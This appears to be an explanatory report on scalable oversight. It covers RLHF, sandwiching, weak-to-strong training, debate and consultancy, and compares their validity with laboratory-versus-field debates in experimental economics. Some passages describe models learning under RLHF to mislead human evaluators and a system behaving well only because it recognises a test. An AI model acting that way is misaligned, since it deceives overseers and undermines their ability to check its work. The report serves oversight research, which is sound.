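# When do experiments on weak AI systems predict how superhuman systems will behave?

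## What does it mean to test a weak system in place of a superhuman one?

Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to let an overseer correctly judge the work of an AI system more capable than itself. The overseer may be a person or another model, and developers may use its judgments to train the system as well as to check it. These methods matter most for systems that surpass people in all areas, but nobody has such a system to test them on. Researchers therefore experiment on stand-ins, or analogues, such as a small model supervising a larger one or a student judging a debate about a story the student has not read. The real case they want to learn about is the target.

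As of late 2026, AI models surpass human experts in some fields, so some overseers already face work that they could not have produced and may be unable to check. The general case, in which no expert anywhere can determine whether the overseer judged well, has not yet occurred.

### Why human feedback runs out

Developers train today's assistants largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training acts only on the score. The three rise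 together while people judge well, but once people can no longer tell good work from bad, an output with a hidden flaw gets as much reward as one without.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A reviewer would have to decide whether the program does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, and whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. At ten lines a minute, reading the code once would take about forty working weeks, and the reviewer might still miss a bug that appears only when two distant parts interact. So the reviewer runs the program, reads a sample and approves what seems to work, and those approvals become the training signal.

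Programs of that length now exist. In January 2026, the coding company Cursor described how hundreds of AI agents had built a web browser in a week without human help, and its chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). According to the company post quoted in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), the agents wrote over a million lines of code, and another agent judged at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Anyone can confirm that the browser partly works by opening it, but this provides no evidence about what the rest of the code does.

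Length and difficulty are separate problems, though. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code, and argue that the volume threatens to overwhelm human review long before the code exceeds what experts can understand. Adding reviewers would help with the volume but not with code that is too difficult for any of them, and an experiment on one problem may be little guide to the other.

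RLHF could teach models to mislead people, but it is less clear that ordinary RLHF already does. Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. After the model was trained with RLHF, people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of this to major bugs in the code, and when they corrected one of the experiments, the effect did not appear. RLHF still gives models an incentive to mislead people, but this study is weak evidence that they learn to do so.

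### Sandwiching

In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, a model's ability at some task is sandwiched between that of non-experts, who cannot do the task reliably, and experts, who can. The task might be giving medical advice, with people who have no medical training as the non-experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues carried out a first, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

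The non-experts stand in for humanity, a present-day model stands in for a superhuman system, and the experts supply the correct answers. The non-experts first use some oversight method to try to get reliable work out of the model, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. Once they are convinced that they have succeeded, they stop, and the experts examine the result and compare it with what the same model does under their own careful supervision. Bowman and colleagues call this the inner loop. In an outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the process until non-experts can succeed on the first attempt without expert correction.

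The 2022 experiment relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, which had 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and could not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. Participants answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU dataset and, with five minutes per question, reading questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words. On both tasks, people working with the unreliable model did better than either alone, but well short of experts. On the exam questions, people alone scored 57 per cent, the model at its best 66, and people with the model 75, against a published estimate of 90 for experts. The corresponding figures for the stories were 49, 67, 77 and 94.

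Some details of the experiment don't match the oversight of a superhuman system. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Overseers of a superhuman system won't have that feedback. One participant in each group of five did so well unaided (84 and 89 per cent) that Bowman and colleagues dropped both from the results, because the design needs non-experts. For the questions about the stories, participants lacked only time, since most educated adults could answer them after half an hour's reading.

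Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, but no such experts exist for a superhuman system. The experiment can show whether people who know no medicine can supervise a model's medical answers without help from doctors. Applying that result to a superhuman system requires the larger assumption that supervising a model that knows more than some people is like supervising one that knows more than everyone.

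### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, took the human out of the experiment as well. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task, then have it label fresh examples. Its labels contain mistakes.
2. Train a much larger model on those flawed labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, a measure of what the model can do under ideal supervision.

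The small model stands for human overseers and the large one for the superhuman system. Correct answers come from existing datasets: labels for language tasks, the best moves in chess puzzles, and recorded human preferences between chatbot replies. The large model may already understand the task from its earlier training on text, in which case even the small model's poor labels could be enough to draw out what it knows. But it may instead learn to reproduce the small model's mistakes.

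Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures where the student ends up between the two:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling 80, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, 1 means bad labels did not lower its score, and a negative value means it did worse than its supervisor. PGR is a share of the gap, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. Scores of 60, 61.5 and 62 also give 0.75. No one could calculate PGR for the target, because the ceiling requires correct labels, which don't exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate.

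### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from a ladder of difficulty. Some tasks people can demonstrate. Others they cannot perform but can judge, such as a robot's backflip. Beyond those lie tasks where they can do neither, and for these the proposal is to have a second model point out the flaws. The game runs as follows:

1. Two models receive the same question.
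2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, and training drives each to win as often as it can.

Suppose two models debate where someone should go on holiday, and a judge decides between them. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, rather than compare everything about the two places. Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a matter for experiment.

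"AI safety via debate" also offers an analogy from the theory of computation, in which the judge is a fast program *H* that answers yes or no. Alone, *H* can settle only questions that are quick to compute. If a model may propose a solution *x* to a question *q* for *H* to check, *H* can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is true", the class called NP. An opponent who may reply with any *y* extends this to "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true". If the number of turns grows in step with the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who applies the rule without error, which human judges are not guaranteed to do.

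An experiment needs a baseline to show whether debate helps. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. They intended it as a worst case of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday users are also in the judge's position when they decide whether to accept one model's answer. But few people consult an assistant that is wrong half the time, so consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat.

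In the main experiment by Michael and colleagues, people played every part. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, stood for the superhuman system and could read a science-fiction story. The judges stood for human overseers and saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. The correct answers came from QuALITY, a dataset whose makers had relied on readers with no time limit. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges and a stronger one as debater, with dataset labels as the correct answers. On several of their tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so they differed only in ability. This is a capability gap, whereas the judges in the first experiment, who had not read the story, faced an information gap. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025),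 in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, tried another kind of gap by giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

### What can carry over

Three kinds of validity help locate what may be wrong with such an experiment. An experiment has internal validity if it shows a real causal effect in its own setting. For example, Michael and colleagues collected debates from February to August 2023 but devised consultancy only in June, so some of the difference between the two might be due to when the sessions took place. An experiment has external validity if the effect also holds in another setting, population or scale, such as with other tasks, other judges or a stronger model.

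Construct validity concerns whether researchers manipulated and measured the thing that the question is about. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show that a judge can be highly accurate in an experiment on oversight without providing any. Suppose a model chooses which answer to defend and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they tried chose the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so this judge would be over 90 per cent accurate. They propose instead to measure the advantage of honesty, which is the logarithm of the judge's confidence in a model that argues for the truth minus the logarithm of its confidence in one that argues for a falsehood. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.29, while a judge that believes everything scores zero because it is equally confident in both.

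The same doubt applies to the word "superhuman" in all these designs. An experiment in which the judges haven't read the stories might replicate perfectly with new stories and new judges, but still test the effect of missing information rather than lesser ability.

Even a sound result from a weak system may only partly apply to a superhuman one. The weak system can predict the size of an effect, its direction, the ranking of methods, or the mechanism behind the effect. Invented figures for a judge's accuracy, in per cent, show how some of the first three predictions can hold while others fail.

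| Setting | No help | Method A | Method B | What the stand-in got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 60 | 80 | 70 | – |
| Target, first possibility | 60 | 66 | 63 | Direction and ranking |
| Target, second possibility | 60 | 63 | 66 | Direction only |
| Target, third possibility | 60 | 57 | 52 | Ranking only |

In the third possibility the stand-in correctly picks the better method, and both methods do harm.

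Predicting the size of an effect requires the closest match between stand-in and target, because everything that affects the size has to be the same, including the difficulty of the tasks, the gap in ability between overseer and system, and the system's skill at misleading. Predicting the direction requires only that no difference between stand-in and target is large enough to reverse the effect. A ranking of methods holds as long as the differences change every method's score by a similar amount. For example, if experimental judges are more careless than real overseers would be, every score may fall while the order stays the same. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate ranked above consultancy on every task, but the size of its advantage over a judge with no help varied, from clear on some tasks to small or absent on others.

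A prediction based on a mechanism requires the weak system to share that mechanism with the superhuman one, but the two can differ a good deal in other ways. Knowing the mechanism can also show which way a number is likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, whereas the large models in their experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the small models that supervised them. If students fail by copying their supervisors' errors, future models should do this more easily than the models in the experiments, so today's PGR is more likely to be too high than too low. But this inference could fail if researchers have missed a mechanism that the weak system lacks altogether. For example, a superhuman system might behave well because it has recognised a test, and that effect could outweigh the one researchers have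 understood.

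## Why do economists disagree about carrying laboratory results over to real markets?

Experimental economists have argued for decades about what laboratory results show about behavior outside the laboratory. A few dozen students trading tokens stand in for a commodity exchange, and a student dividing ten dollars with a stranger stands in for anyone who has to weigh their own interests against someone else's. Unlike researchers who study the oversight of superhuman AI, economists can often check their results against the real setting. Both sides agree that laboratory results carry over in some form, but they disagree about which parts carry over and how much a better experimental design can improve the match.

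### Induced value and parallelism

To test the theory of supply and demand, an experimenter needs to know the supply and demand curves, which nobody knows in an ordinary market. Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his laboratory work, solved this problem by paying people in a way that gives them preferences the experimenter knows. He set out this idea, which he called induced value, in 1976. For example, the experimenter tells a buyer that she can redeem a token for nine dollars. If she buys it for six, she keeps three. She gains from buying at any price below nine dollars, whatever she thinks of tokens.

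The same reasoning works for several tokens. Let *R*(*q*) be what the experimenter pays for *q* tokens, *p* the price of each, and *V* the value that the buyer puts on money. She chooses *q* to maximise *V*(*R*(*q*) − *pq*). As long as she prefers more money to less, her best choice satisfies

$$R'(q) = p$$

where *R*′(*q*) is what one more token adds to her payment. *V* has dropped out, so the payment schedule is her demand curve whatever her own tastes are. Nagatsu and Favereau (2019), in *Two strands of field experiments in economics*, describe induced value as part of a long effort to tighten control. In a classroom market that Edward Chamberlin ran in the 1940s, students had walked about and bargained as they liked, and later experimenters gradually removed such freedoms.

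In 1982 Smith named four conditions that a laboratory economy should meet. Nonsatiation means people always want more of the reward. Saliency means the reward depends on what they do, under rules they understand, so a flat fee for turning up doesn't count. Dominance means the reward outweighs everything else that might influence people in the session, such as boredom or the effort of thinking. Privacy means each person knows only their own payoffs, which leaves little room for envy or kindness.

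These conditions give experimenters control inside the laboratory. To apply results outside it, Smith added parallelism, the principle that what holds for people and institutions in a laboratory economy also holds in other economies where similar conditions apply. Students who trade for real money under real rules form a market, if a small one, and under parallelism the same laws of behaviour apply there as in markets outside. But the principle doesn't establish which conditions matter or whether a particular market meets them. If a result fails outside the laboratory, its defender can always answer that something must have been different. The principle can therefore be tested only if someone names the relevant condition in advance.

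*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) reports how Colin Camerer, a prominent defender of laboratory work, interprets parallelism. In his view, students in a simulated currency market need not behave like professional traders, as long as being a student rather than a professional makes about as much difference in the laboratory as it does outside.

### The Levitt–List model

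Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, doubted that conditions in the laboratory are usually similar to those in real markets. They focused on games that measure social preferences, meaning concern for fairness or for other people's welfare. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. More than 60 per cent of players usually give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the sum. In a public goods game, players can pay into a fund that benefits the whole group, and those who play once contribute about half of their money. Some economists had concluded from such results that social preferences matter in a wide range of real settings.

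According to Levitt and List, behaviour in a laboratory depends on money and at least five other factors: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, self-selection into the experiment, and the stakes. The experimenter controls only part of the context. For example, when researchers ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies, the Orma of Kenya gave generously in the public goods game because they recognised it as a *harambee*, a collection that households make for a local road or school, although the rules didn't mention one.

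Levitt and List put the main factors into a model of one person's choice:

$$U_i(a,v,n,s) = M_i(a,v,n,s) + W_i(a,v)$$

Here *i* is the person and *a* is the action. *W* is the benefit from the money the action brings, and *M* is its moral benefit, which is negative if the person thinks the action wrong. The stakes, *v*, are the monetary value of the game, *n* is the strength of the social norm or law against the action, and *s* is the amount of scrutiny. The person chooses *a* to make the total, *U*, as large as possible. The stakes affect both *W* and *M* because a larger sum gives the person more to gain and usually gives somebody else more to lose. Context and self-selection have no separate symbols, but they enter through the norms people bring with them and through differences between people.

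Suppose someone chooses what share of a sum of money to keep. They will increase their share until the benefit of keeping a little more equals the moral discomfort of doing so. More scrutiny increases that discomfort, so they keep less. Higher stakes could lead them to keep a larger or smaller share, because both the benefit and the discomfort grow.

An invented special case makes this concrete. Let *W* = *va* and *M* = −½*snv*<sup>*b*</sup>*a*², where *b* sets how fast guilt grows with the sum. The best choice is then

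$$a = \frac{v^{1-b}}{sn}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the scrutiny halves the share that the person keeps. If *b* is below 1, guilt grows more slowly than the money and people keep a larger share as stakes rise. If *b* equals 1, stakes make no difference, and if it is above 1, people become more generous as the sums grow. Levitt and List expect people to become more selfish as a rule but allow for exceptions, and they concede that the evidence on stakes only partly fits.

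In most laboratory experiments, people are watched more closely and have less at stake than in the markets being studied. If *b* is below 1, both differences should make people look more generous than they are. The error may be larger if cooperative people are more likely to volunteer. The best-known evidence is List's own experiment with sports-card dealers, who rewarded generous buyers in the laboratory but mostly did not at a trade show.

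Laboratory experiments can also understate how well people behave elsewhere. People may behave better in front of their children or a television audience than in front of an experimenter, and Levitt found no discrimination by players on the game show *The Weakest Link* against women or black contestants. Laboratory games usually pair anonymous strangers, so they may understate generosity between friends. They may also understate it in occupations that attract generous people, such as the clergy. Economists can therefore use the model to work out the direction of the error only after comparing a particular laboratory with a particular target setting.

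*M* and the effect of scrutiny both disappear when a choice has no moral side, such as the choice between a stock fund and a bond fund. This helps explain why the criticism applies less to Smith's markets than to dictator games. Smith's privacy condition hides what other people earn, whereas a dictator has to know what the other player will get.

### Direction or size

In a critical reply published in 2011, Camerer argued that experimenters can change most of the features that Levitt and List complain about. They can raise the stakes, recruit professionals or describe the task in realistic terms. He made an exception for obtrusive observation, because American rules on research with human subjects generally require it. He also argued that results must carry over to a particular setting when an experiment is meant to guide a policy, but that whether they do is irrelevant when it is meant to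 uncover general principles. Kessler and Vesterlund, who otherwise defend the laboratory, reject this last point because a principle is general only if it holds in other places with similar characteristics.

*On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013) quotes and disputes Camerer's boldest claim, that no replicated evidence shows laboratory data failing to match the main features of field data when experimenters have deliberately matched the two settings closely. That condition makes the claim hard to refute, because few experiments match their target closely, and when one fails, the failure itself suggests that the match was poor. Camerer makes a stronger argument by comparing estimates of loss aversion (how much more people mind losses than they value gains) and of the preference for immediate rewards. The estimates varied about as much among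 laboratory studies, and among field studies, as they did between the two groups. Some apparent failures of the laboratory may therefore be the ordinary variation between any two settings.

Armin Falk and James Heckman, who also defended laboratory experiments, in 2009, wrote the problem in a general form:

$$Y = f(X_1, X_2, \ldots, X_N)$$

An outcome *Y* depends on a set of causes, *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on. An experiment changes *X*₁ and holds the others at their values in that setting. Falk and Heckman show that the size of the effect carries over to other settings if it is linear in *X*₁ and doesn't depend on the other causes. For example, if *Y* = 3*X*₁ + 2*X*₂, raising *X*₁ by one always raises *Y* by three. But if *Y* = *X*₁*X*₂, raising *X*₁ by one raises *Y* by the value of *X*₂, which can differ between settings. Field experiments have the same problem because they also hold the other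 causes at particular values.

Kessler and Vesterlund point out that for the direction of an effect to carry over, *Y* only has to move consistently one way as *X*₁ rises, whatever values the other causes take. In the second example, the direction is the same for every positive *X*₂. In an oversight experiment, *Y* might be a judge's accuracy, *X*₁ whether the judge hears a debate, and *X*₂ the capability gap between judge and debaters. Even the direction of debate's effect is uncertain if the gap in the target is far outside the range anyone has tested.

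Kessler and Vesterlund argue that most experimenters want to know only the direction of an effect. Nobody expects the dollar difference in revenue between two kinds of auction in a laboratory to be the same in a real market. Levitt and List had also written that qualitative findings would probably carry over even where magnitudes did not, so on this reading the two sides disagree much less than their tone suggests. Kessler and Vesterlund add that, to their knowledge, none of the disputed differences between laboratories and markets has been found to reverse the direction of a laboratory effect.

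However, their own chapter reports that all-pay charity auctions, in which losing bidders also pay, raised more money than other methods in the laboratory but less in the field, where potential donors could stay away. Kessler and Vesterlund blame the model behind the experiment, which wrongly assumed that everyone would take part, rather than the laboratory method. This is a fair defence of laboratories, but it is little help to a charity that had only the laboratory result to go on, because the mistaken assumption was discovered when the auctions failed.

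Laboratory experiments can also miss an effect that appears in the field. Kessler and Vesterlund think a factor with no influence under tight control is unlikely to matter in a messier setting. Yet Al-Ubaydli and List describe a study by Daniel Rondeau and List of leadership gifts, which are large donations that a charity announces to encourage others. These gifts did little to raise donations in the laboratory, but simply announcing one worked well in a mailing to 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada.

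### What better design cannot remove

Al-Ubaydli and List answer Camerer that redesigning a laboratory experiment can't change the fact that people have to agree to take part. Randomly assigning the volunteers to groups measures the effect on volunteers only. If a training scheme helps those who expect to benefit, and those people sign up, the experiment will overstate how much the scheme would help everyone else.

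Robert Slonim and colleagues measured this kind of selection among 892 students in an introductory economics course. Nearly all completed tasks and a survey in class, then received an invitation to a laboratory session. Those who came tended to have less money to spend and more free time, to be more interested in economics, and to volunteer more often. On these measures, the laboratory over-represented such students by more than two to one. The study doesn't by itself show that this selection would change experimental results, and Al-Ubaydli and List acknowledge that they have seen little effect of selection in their own field studies where people knew about the experiment.

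Laboratory experiments also restrict what people can do. If the rules of a dictator game let the dictator take money from the other player as well as give it, gifts mostly disappear. An experimenter can add the option to take, but only after thinking of it, and everyday life offers many other options.

Al-Ubaydli and List then ask how different a setting can be from an experiment before the result should no longer change anyone's beliefs about it. Suppose a researcher raises the sales tax in two cities, one with an average income of $20,000 and the other $35,000, and revenue rises in both. A cautious researcher would extend the finding to a city with an average income of $35,100, which Al-Ubaydli and List call local generalisability. Extending it to a city at $30,000 requires global generalisability, the assumption that even a large change in circumstances has little influence on the effect.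 They argue that anyone who accepts only local generalisability should prefer field experiments, because results from a real market then extend to similar real markets, while laboratory results extend mostly to other artificial settings. For someone who accepts global generalisability, neither method is clearly better.

Falk and Heckman doubted that the differences between the laboratory and the field change effects very much. Only comparing results from both can show whether they were right.

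By June 2026, List was worried that economists had taken the criticism too far. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List 2026), he notes that the share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000. He argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities, so their results can differ without either being wrong. He sorts experiments by who takes part, whether the setting is artificial, and whether people know they are being studied.

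| Design | People | Setting | Aware of the study? | Sources of difference from the market studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Usually students | Artificial | Yes | People, setting, awareness, participation |
| Artefactual field | From the market | Artificial | Yes | Setting, awareness, participation |
| Framed field | From the market | Natural | Yes | Awareness, participation |
| Natural field | From the market | Natural | No | None |

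Let *τ*° be the average effect in the market under study, among people who don't know about the experiment. The laboratory result differs from it by

$$\tau^{lab} - \tau^{\circ} = \Delta_S + \Delta_E + \Delta_A + \Delta_P$$

where the four terms are the contributions of the people (*S*), the environment (*E*), awareness (*A*) and the decision to participate (*P*). Each step down the table removes at least one term, so a researcher who runs all four designs can see where a difference comes from.

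The terms may not be independent, though. In one experiment, chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting than students in laboratory games. Levitt and List suggest that the executives may be more trusting in general, may be more affected by observation, or may have found the sums trivial. If replacing students with executives also changes how people react to observation, the size of each term depends on the order in which the researcher makes the changes.

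The "none" in the last row is true by definition, because *τ*° refers to the market where the experiment takes place. List gives the example of a retailer that tests a policy on its Atlanta customers in 2026. The result is exact for them, but applying it to customers in Phoenix in 2030 requires a further argument.

List still wants laboratory experiments because field experiments give up control of other factors. Customers compare prices with one another, ignore letters and drop out of the data. If a theory fails in the field, the researcher can't tell whether the theory is wrong about how people behave or the market never met its assumptions. In a laboratory, the experimenter can impose those assumptions and test only the behaviour, although participants may still misunderstand the situation, for instance by treating a single encounter as the start of a relationship because most encounters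 in their lives have been.

### Direct comparisons

The best case for laboratory experiments comes from research on peer effects at work, the tendency of people to produce more when those around them do. *Peer effects on worker output in the laboratory generalize to the field* (Herbst and Mas, 2015) compared 11 laboratory studies with 23 field studies that estimated how much a worker's productivity changes when a co-worker's does. The overall average was 0.12, meaning that a worker produces about 1.2 per cent more when a co-worker produces 10 per cent more. The average was 0.15 in the laboratory and 0.11 in the field, according to Pacific Standard's *Do Economics Experiments Have Anything to Do With Reality?*. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.04 (P = 0.55), and the difference fell to 0.03 when Herbst and Mas accounted for pay schemes and the complexity of the work. They had not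 expected the size of the effect to carry over, since even defenders of laboratory experiments had mostly claimed only that the direction would.

The agreement is imprecise. A difference of 0.04 with that P-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.09 to 0.17, so the true laboratory effect could still be more than double the field effect. Results also varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.16 around the average of 0.12. If effects follow a bell curve, the effect would be negative in more than a fifth of settings. The laboratory studies as a group gave a good estimate of the average effect in workplaces, but a single experiment could easily give a particular employer the wrong answer, even about the direction of the effect.

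Social-preference games did much worse in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015). Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students of the University of London, for three sessions in one week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games for money, including dictator, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task and collected their £30 in notes and coins. On their way out, a research assistant asked for help with some boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or asked for a donation to one of two charities or to the laboratory's research, depending on the day.

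Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them. One was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. Correlations with past behaviour were little better, and none exceeded 0.2. Yet people were fairly consistent from one game to another, so the games did measure something stable about how people play games.

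Some of the field tests were weak. Only 44 to 73 people faced each situation, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. In one situation, 88 per cent of the people asked to carry boxes agreed, which left little variation for any game to predict. But the three requests for money together involved 180 people, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.15 in the games where everyone played the same role, and none appeared there either. So a strong link between the games and donations is unlikely, though a weak one is still possible.

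Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier came closer to matching the two settings. The University of Zurich regularly asks its students to give to two social funds, and Benz and Meier had records of who gave. They invited some of these students to an experiment where the students could give to the same funds out of money the experimenters provided. Those who gave more in one setting tended to give more in the other, but the amounts differed widely. Students who had never given to the funds gave away 60 per cent of the money in the laboratory, according to Levitt and List, or 75 per cent according to Al-Ubaydli and List, who cite a later version of the study. Students who gave nothing to the funds in the two years after the experiment had also given away more than half of the money in the laboratory.

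Levitt and List attribute the difference to scrutiny, but the students were also giving away money they had just received. List's 2026 paper mentions a dictator game in which players first earned the money and then chose anonymously how much to give, and over 95 per cent gave nothing. Benz and Meier's comparison can't separate the two explanations, although either would make people give more in the laboratory than outside it.

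### What separates the successes from the failures

These comparisons test different kinds of prediction. Herbst and Mas averaged the results of many studies to see how people respond on average when something changes. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether the games could identify the more generous individuals, which is much harder because it depends on everything else that makes people differ on a given day. Their result doesn't contradict Kessler and Vesterlund, since a change in the rules could make people more generous both in a game and on the street even if different people responded in each place. In Benz and Meier's study, students who gave more in the experiment also tended to give more outside it, but the amounts they gave differed between the two settings.

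The kind of prediction can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments on charity auctions and leadership gifts also measured average responses to a change, and their results still failed to carry over. Another difference is that the likely cause of peer effects is present in both the laboratory and the workplace, since in both places people work near others and can notice how fast they work. The laboratory charity auctions left out the choice to stay away, which turned out to determine how much money the real auctions raised. Al-Ubaydli and List expect laboratory results to predict real behavior better when moral concerns are absent, the task is easy to work out, experience matters little or comes quickly, and the experiment preserves the important features of the real problem. Smith's markets fit this description better than dictator games do.

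An experiment by Jan Stoop and colleagues shows how researchers can find the feature that makes laboratory and field results differ. They had recreational fishermen play a version of a public goods game that replaced payments into a fund with fishing, and found little of the cooperation that laboratories usually report. When the fishermen played the standard game, they cooperated much as other people do, both in a laboratory and in the field. This ruled out the fishermen and the laboratory as the cause and left the task itself, even though in theory the two tasks gave people the same incentives.

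Sometimes the two sides agree on the facts and still disagree on whether a result has carried over. Uri Gneezy and List hired people for a six-hour job and gave some of them an unexpected raise. Those workers produced more at first, as laboratory experiments lasting about an hour had suggested they would, but the difference had disappeared by the fourth hour. Camerer counts the early hours as a success for the laboratory. Al-Ubaydli and List count the experiment as a failure, because economists had used the laboratory result to help explain unemployment, and that explanation requires the extra effort to last.

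## Does a result come from the rules or from the ability of those who play by them?

An oversight method such as debate is a set of rules about who speaks, what they may show and who decides. An auction is also a set of rules, and for sixty years economists have kept those rules fixed while changing the participants, using students, programs that bid at random and, recently, language models. When the outcome stays the same with different participants, we can learn a good deal about strong participants from a test on weak ones. Smith's parallelism requires the relevant conditions to match, and these experiments show when ability is one of those conditions.

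### The double auction

Most large financial exchanges run a continuous double auction. At any moment, a buyer may announce a price she would pay (a bid), and a seller may announce a price he would accept (an ask). A buyer may also accept the lowest ask, and a seller the highest bid. There is no auctioneer, and traders know what the goods are worth to themselves but not to others.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, uses a market small enough to work through by hand. Each trader can buy or sell one unit.

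| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' values | 100 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Sellers' costs | 30 | 45 | 65 | 85 |

At a price of 67, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell. At 75, the buyer with a value of 70 drops out, so three sellers compete for two buyers and push the price down. At 60, the seller with a cost of 65 drops out, and the buyers push the price up. Any price from 65 to 70 balances the two sides, and economists call such a price the competitive price. The gains from the three trades are the buyers' values minus the sellers' costs, (100 + 90 + 70) − (30 + 45 + 65) = 120, which is the most this market can produce. Efficiency is the share of that maximum that the traders obtain.

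Economic theory predicts the competitive price but doesn't explain how traders who know little would find it. Smith showed in 1962 that they do. His first market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and theory predicted six trades at $2.00. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reprints the results. The average price was $1.80 in the first trading period and $2.03 in the fifth, while the typical distance of prices from $2.00 fell from 11.8 to 3.5 per cent.

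### Traders with no intelligence

In the late 1980s Shyam Sunder taught a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, and his students challenged him to enter a program of his own. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that he and Dhananjay Gode wrote one in a single line of code. Sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random price between zero and their value. Twelve copies of this program, trading with one another, brought prices close to the competitive level and obtained about 99 per cent of the possible gains, the same as the students had when they traded by hand. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

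*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) found that banning loss-making offers was enough to bring random traders close to full efficiency. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and doesn't depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a buyer with value *v* pays price *p* to a seller with cost *c*, their combined gain is

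$$(v - p) + (p - c) = v - c$$

The price cancels out when the traders' gains are added together, so skill at bargaining moves money from one trader to the other, but the total depends only on who trades. Even a wrong trade often lowers the total only slightly. If the buyer with a value of 50 in Chupilkin's market buys from the seller with a cost of 30, they gain 20 and the others can still gain 80, for a total of 100 out of a possible 120.

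The rules also limit how much wrong trades can cost on average. Suppose one unit is for sale at no cost, one buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of buyers value it at *β*, which is less than 1. Everyone bids at random up to their own value and the highest bid wins. Someone in the crowd will bid almost *β*, so the right buyer loses whenever her own bid falls below *β*, which happens with probability *β*. The market then loses 1 − *β*, and the expected loss is

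$$\beta(1-\beta) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

A crowd that values the unit at very little rarely wins it, and little value is lost when the winning crowd values it at nearly 1. Efficiency therefore averages at least 75 per cent, whatever *β* is. Sunder reports that the minimum rises to 81 per cent if sellers also make offers and the market collects all offers before matching them. Efficiency also depends on repeated bidding, because with one buyer who values the unit at 1 and one seller with no costs, a single random bid exceeds a single random ask only half the time.

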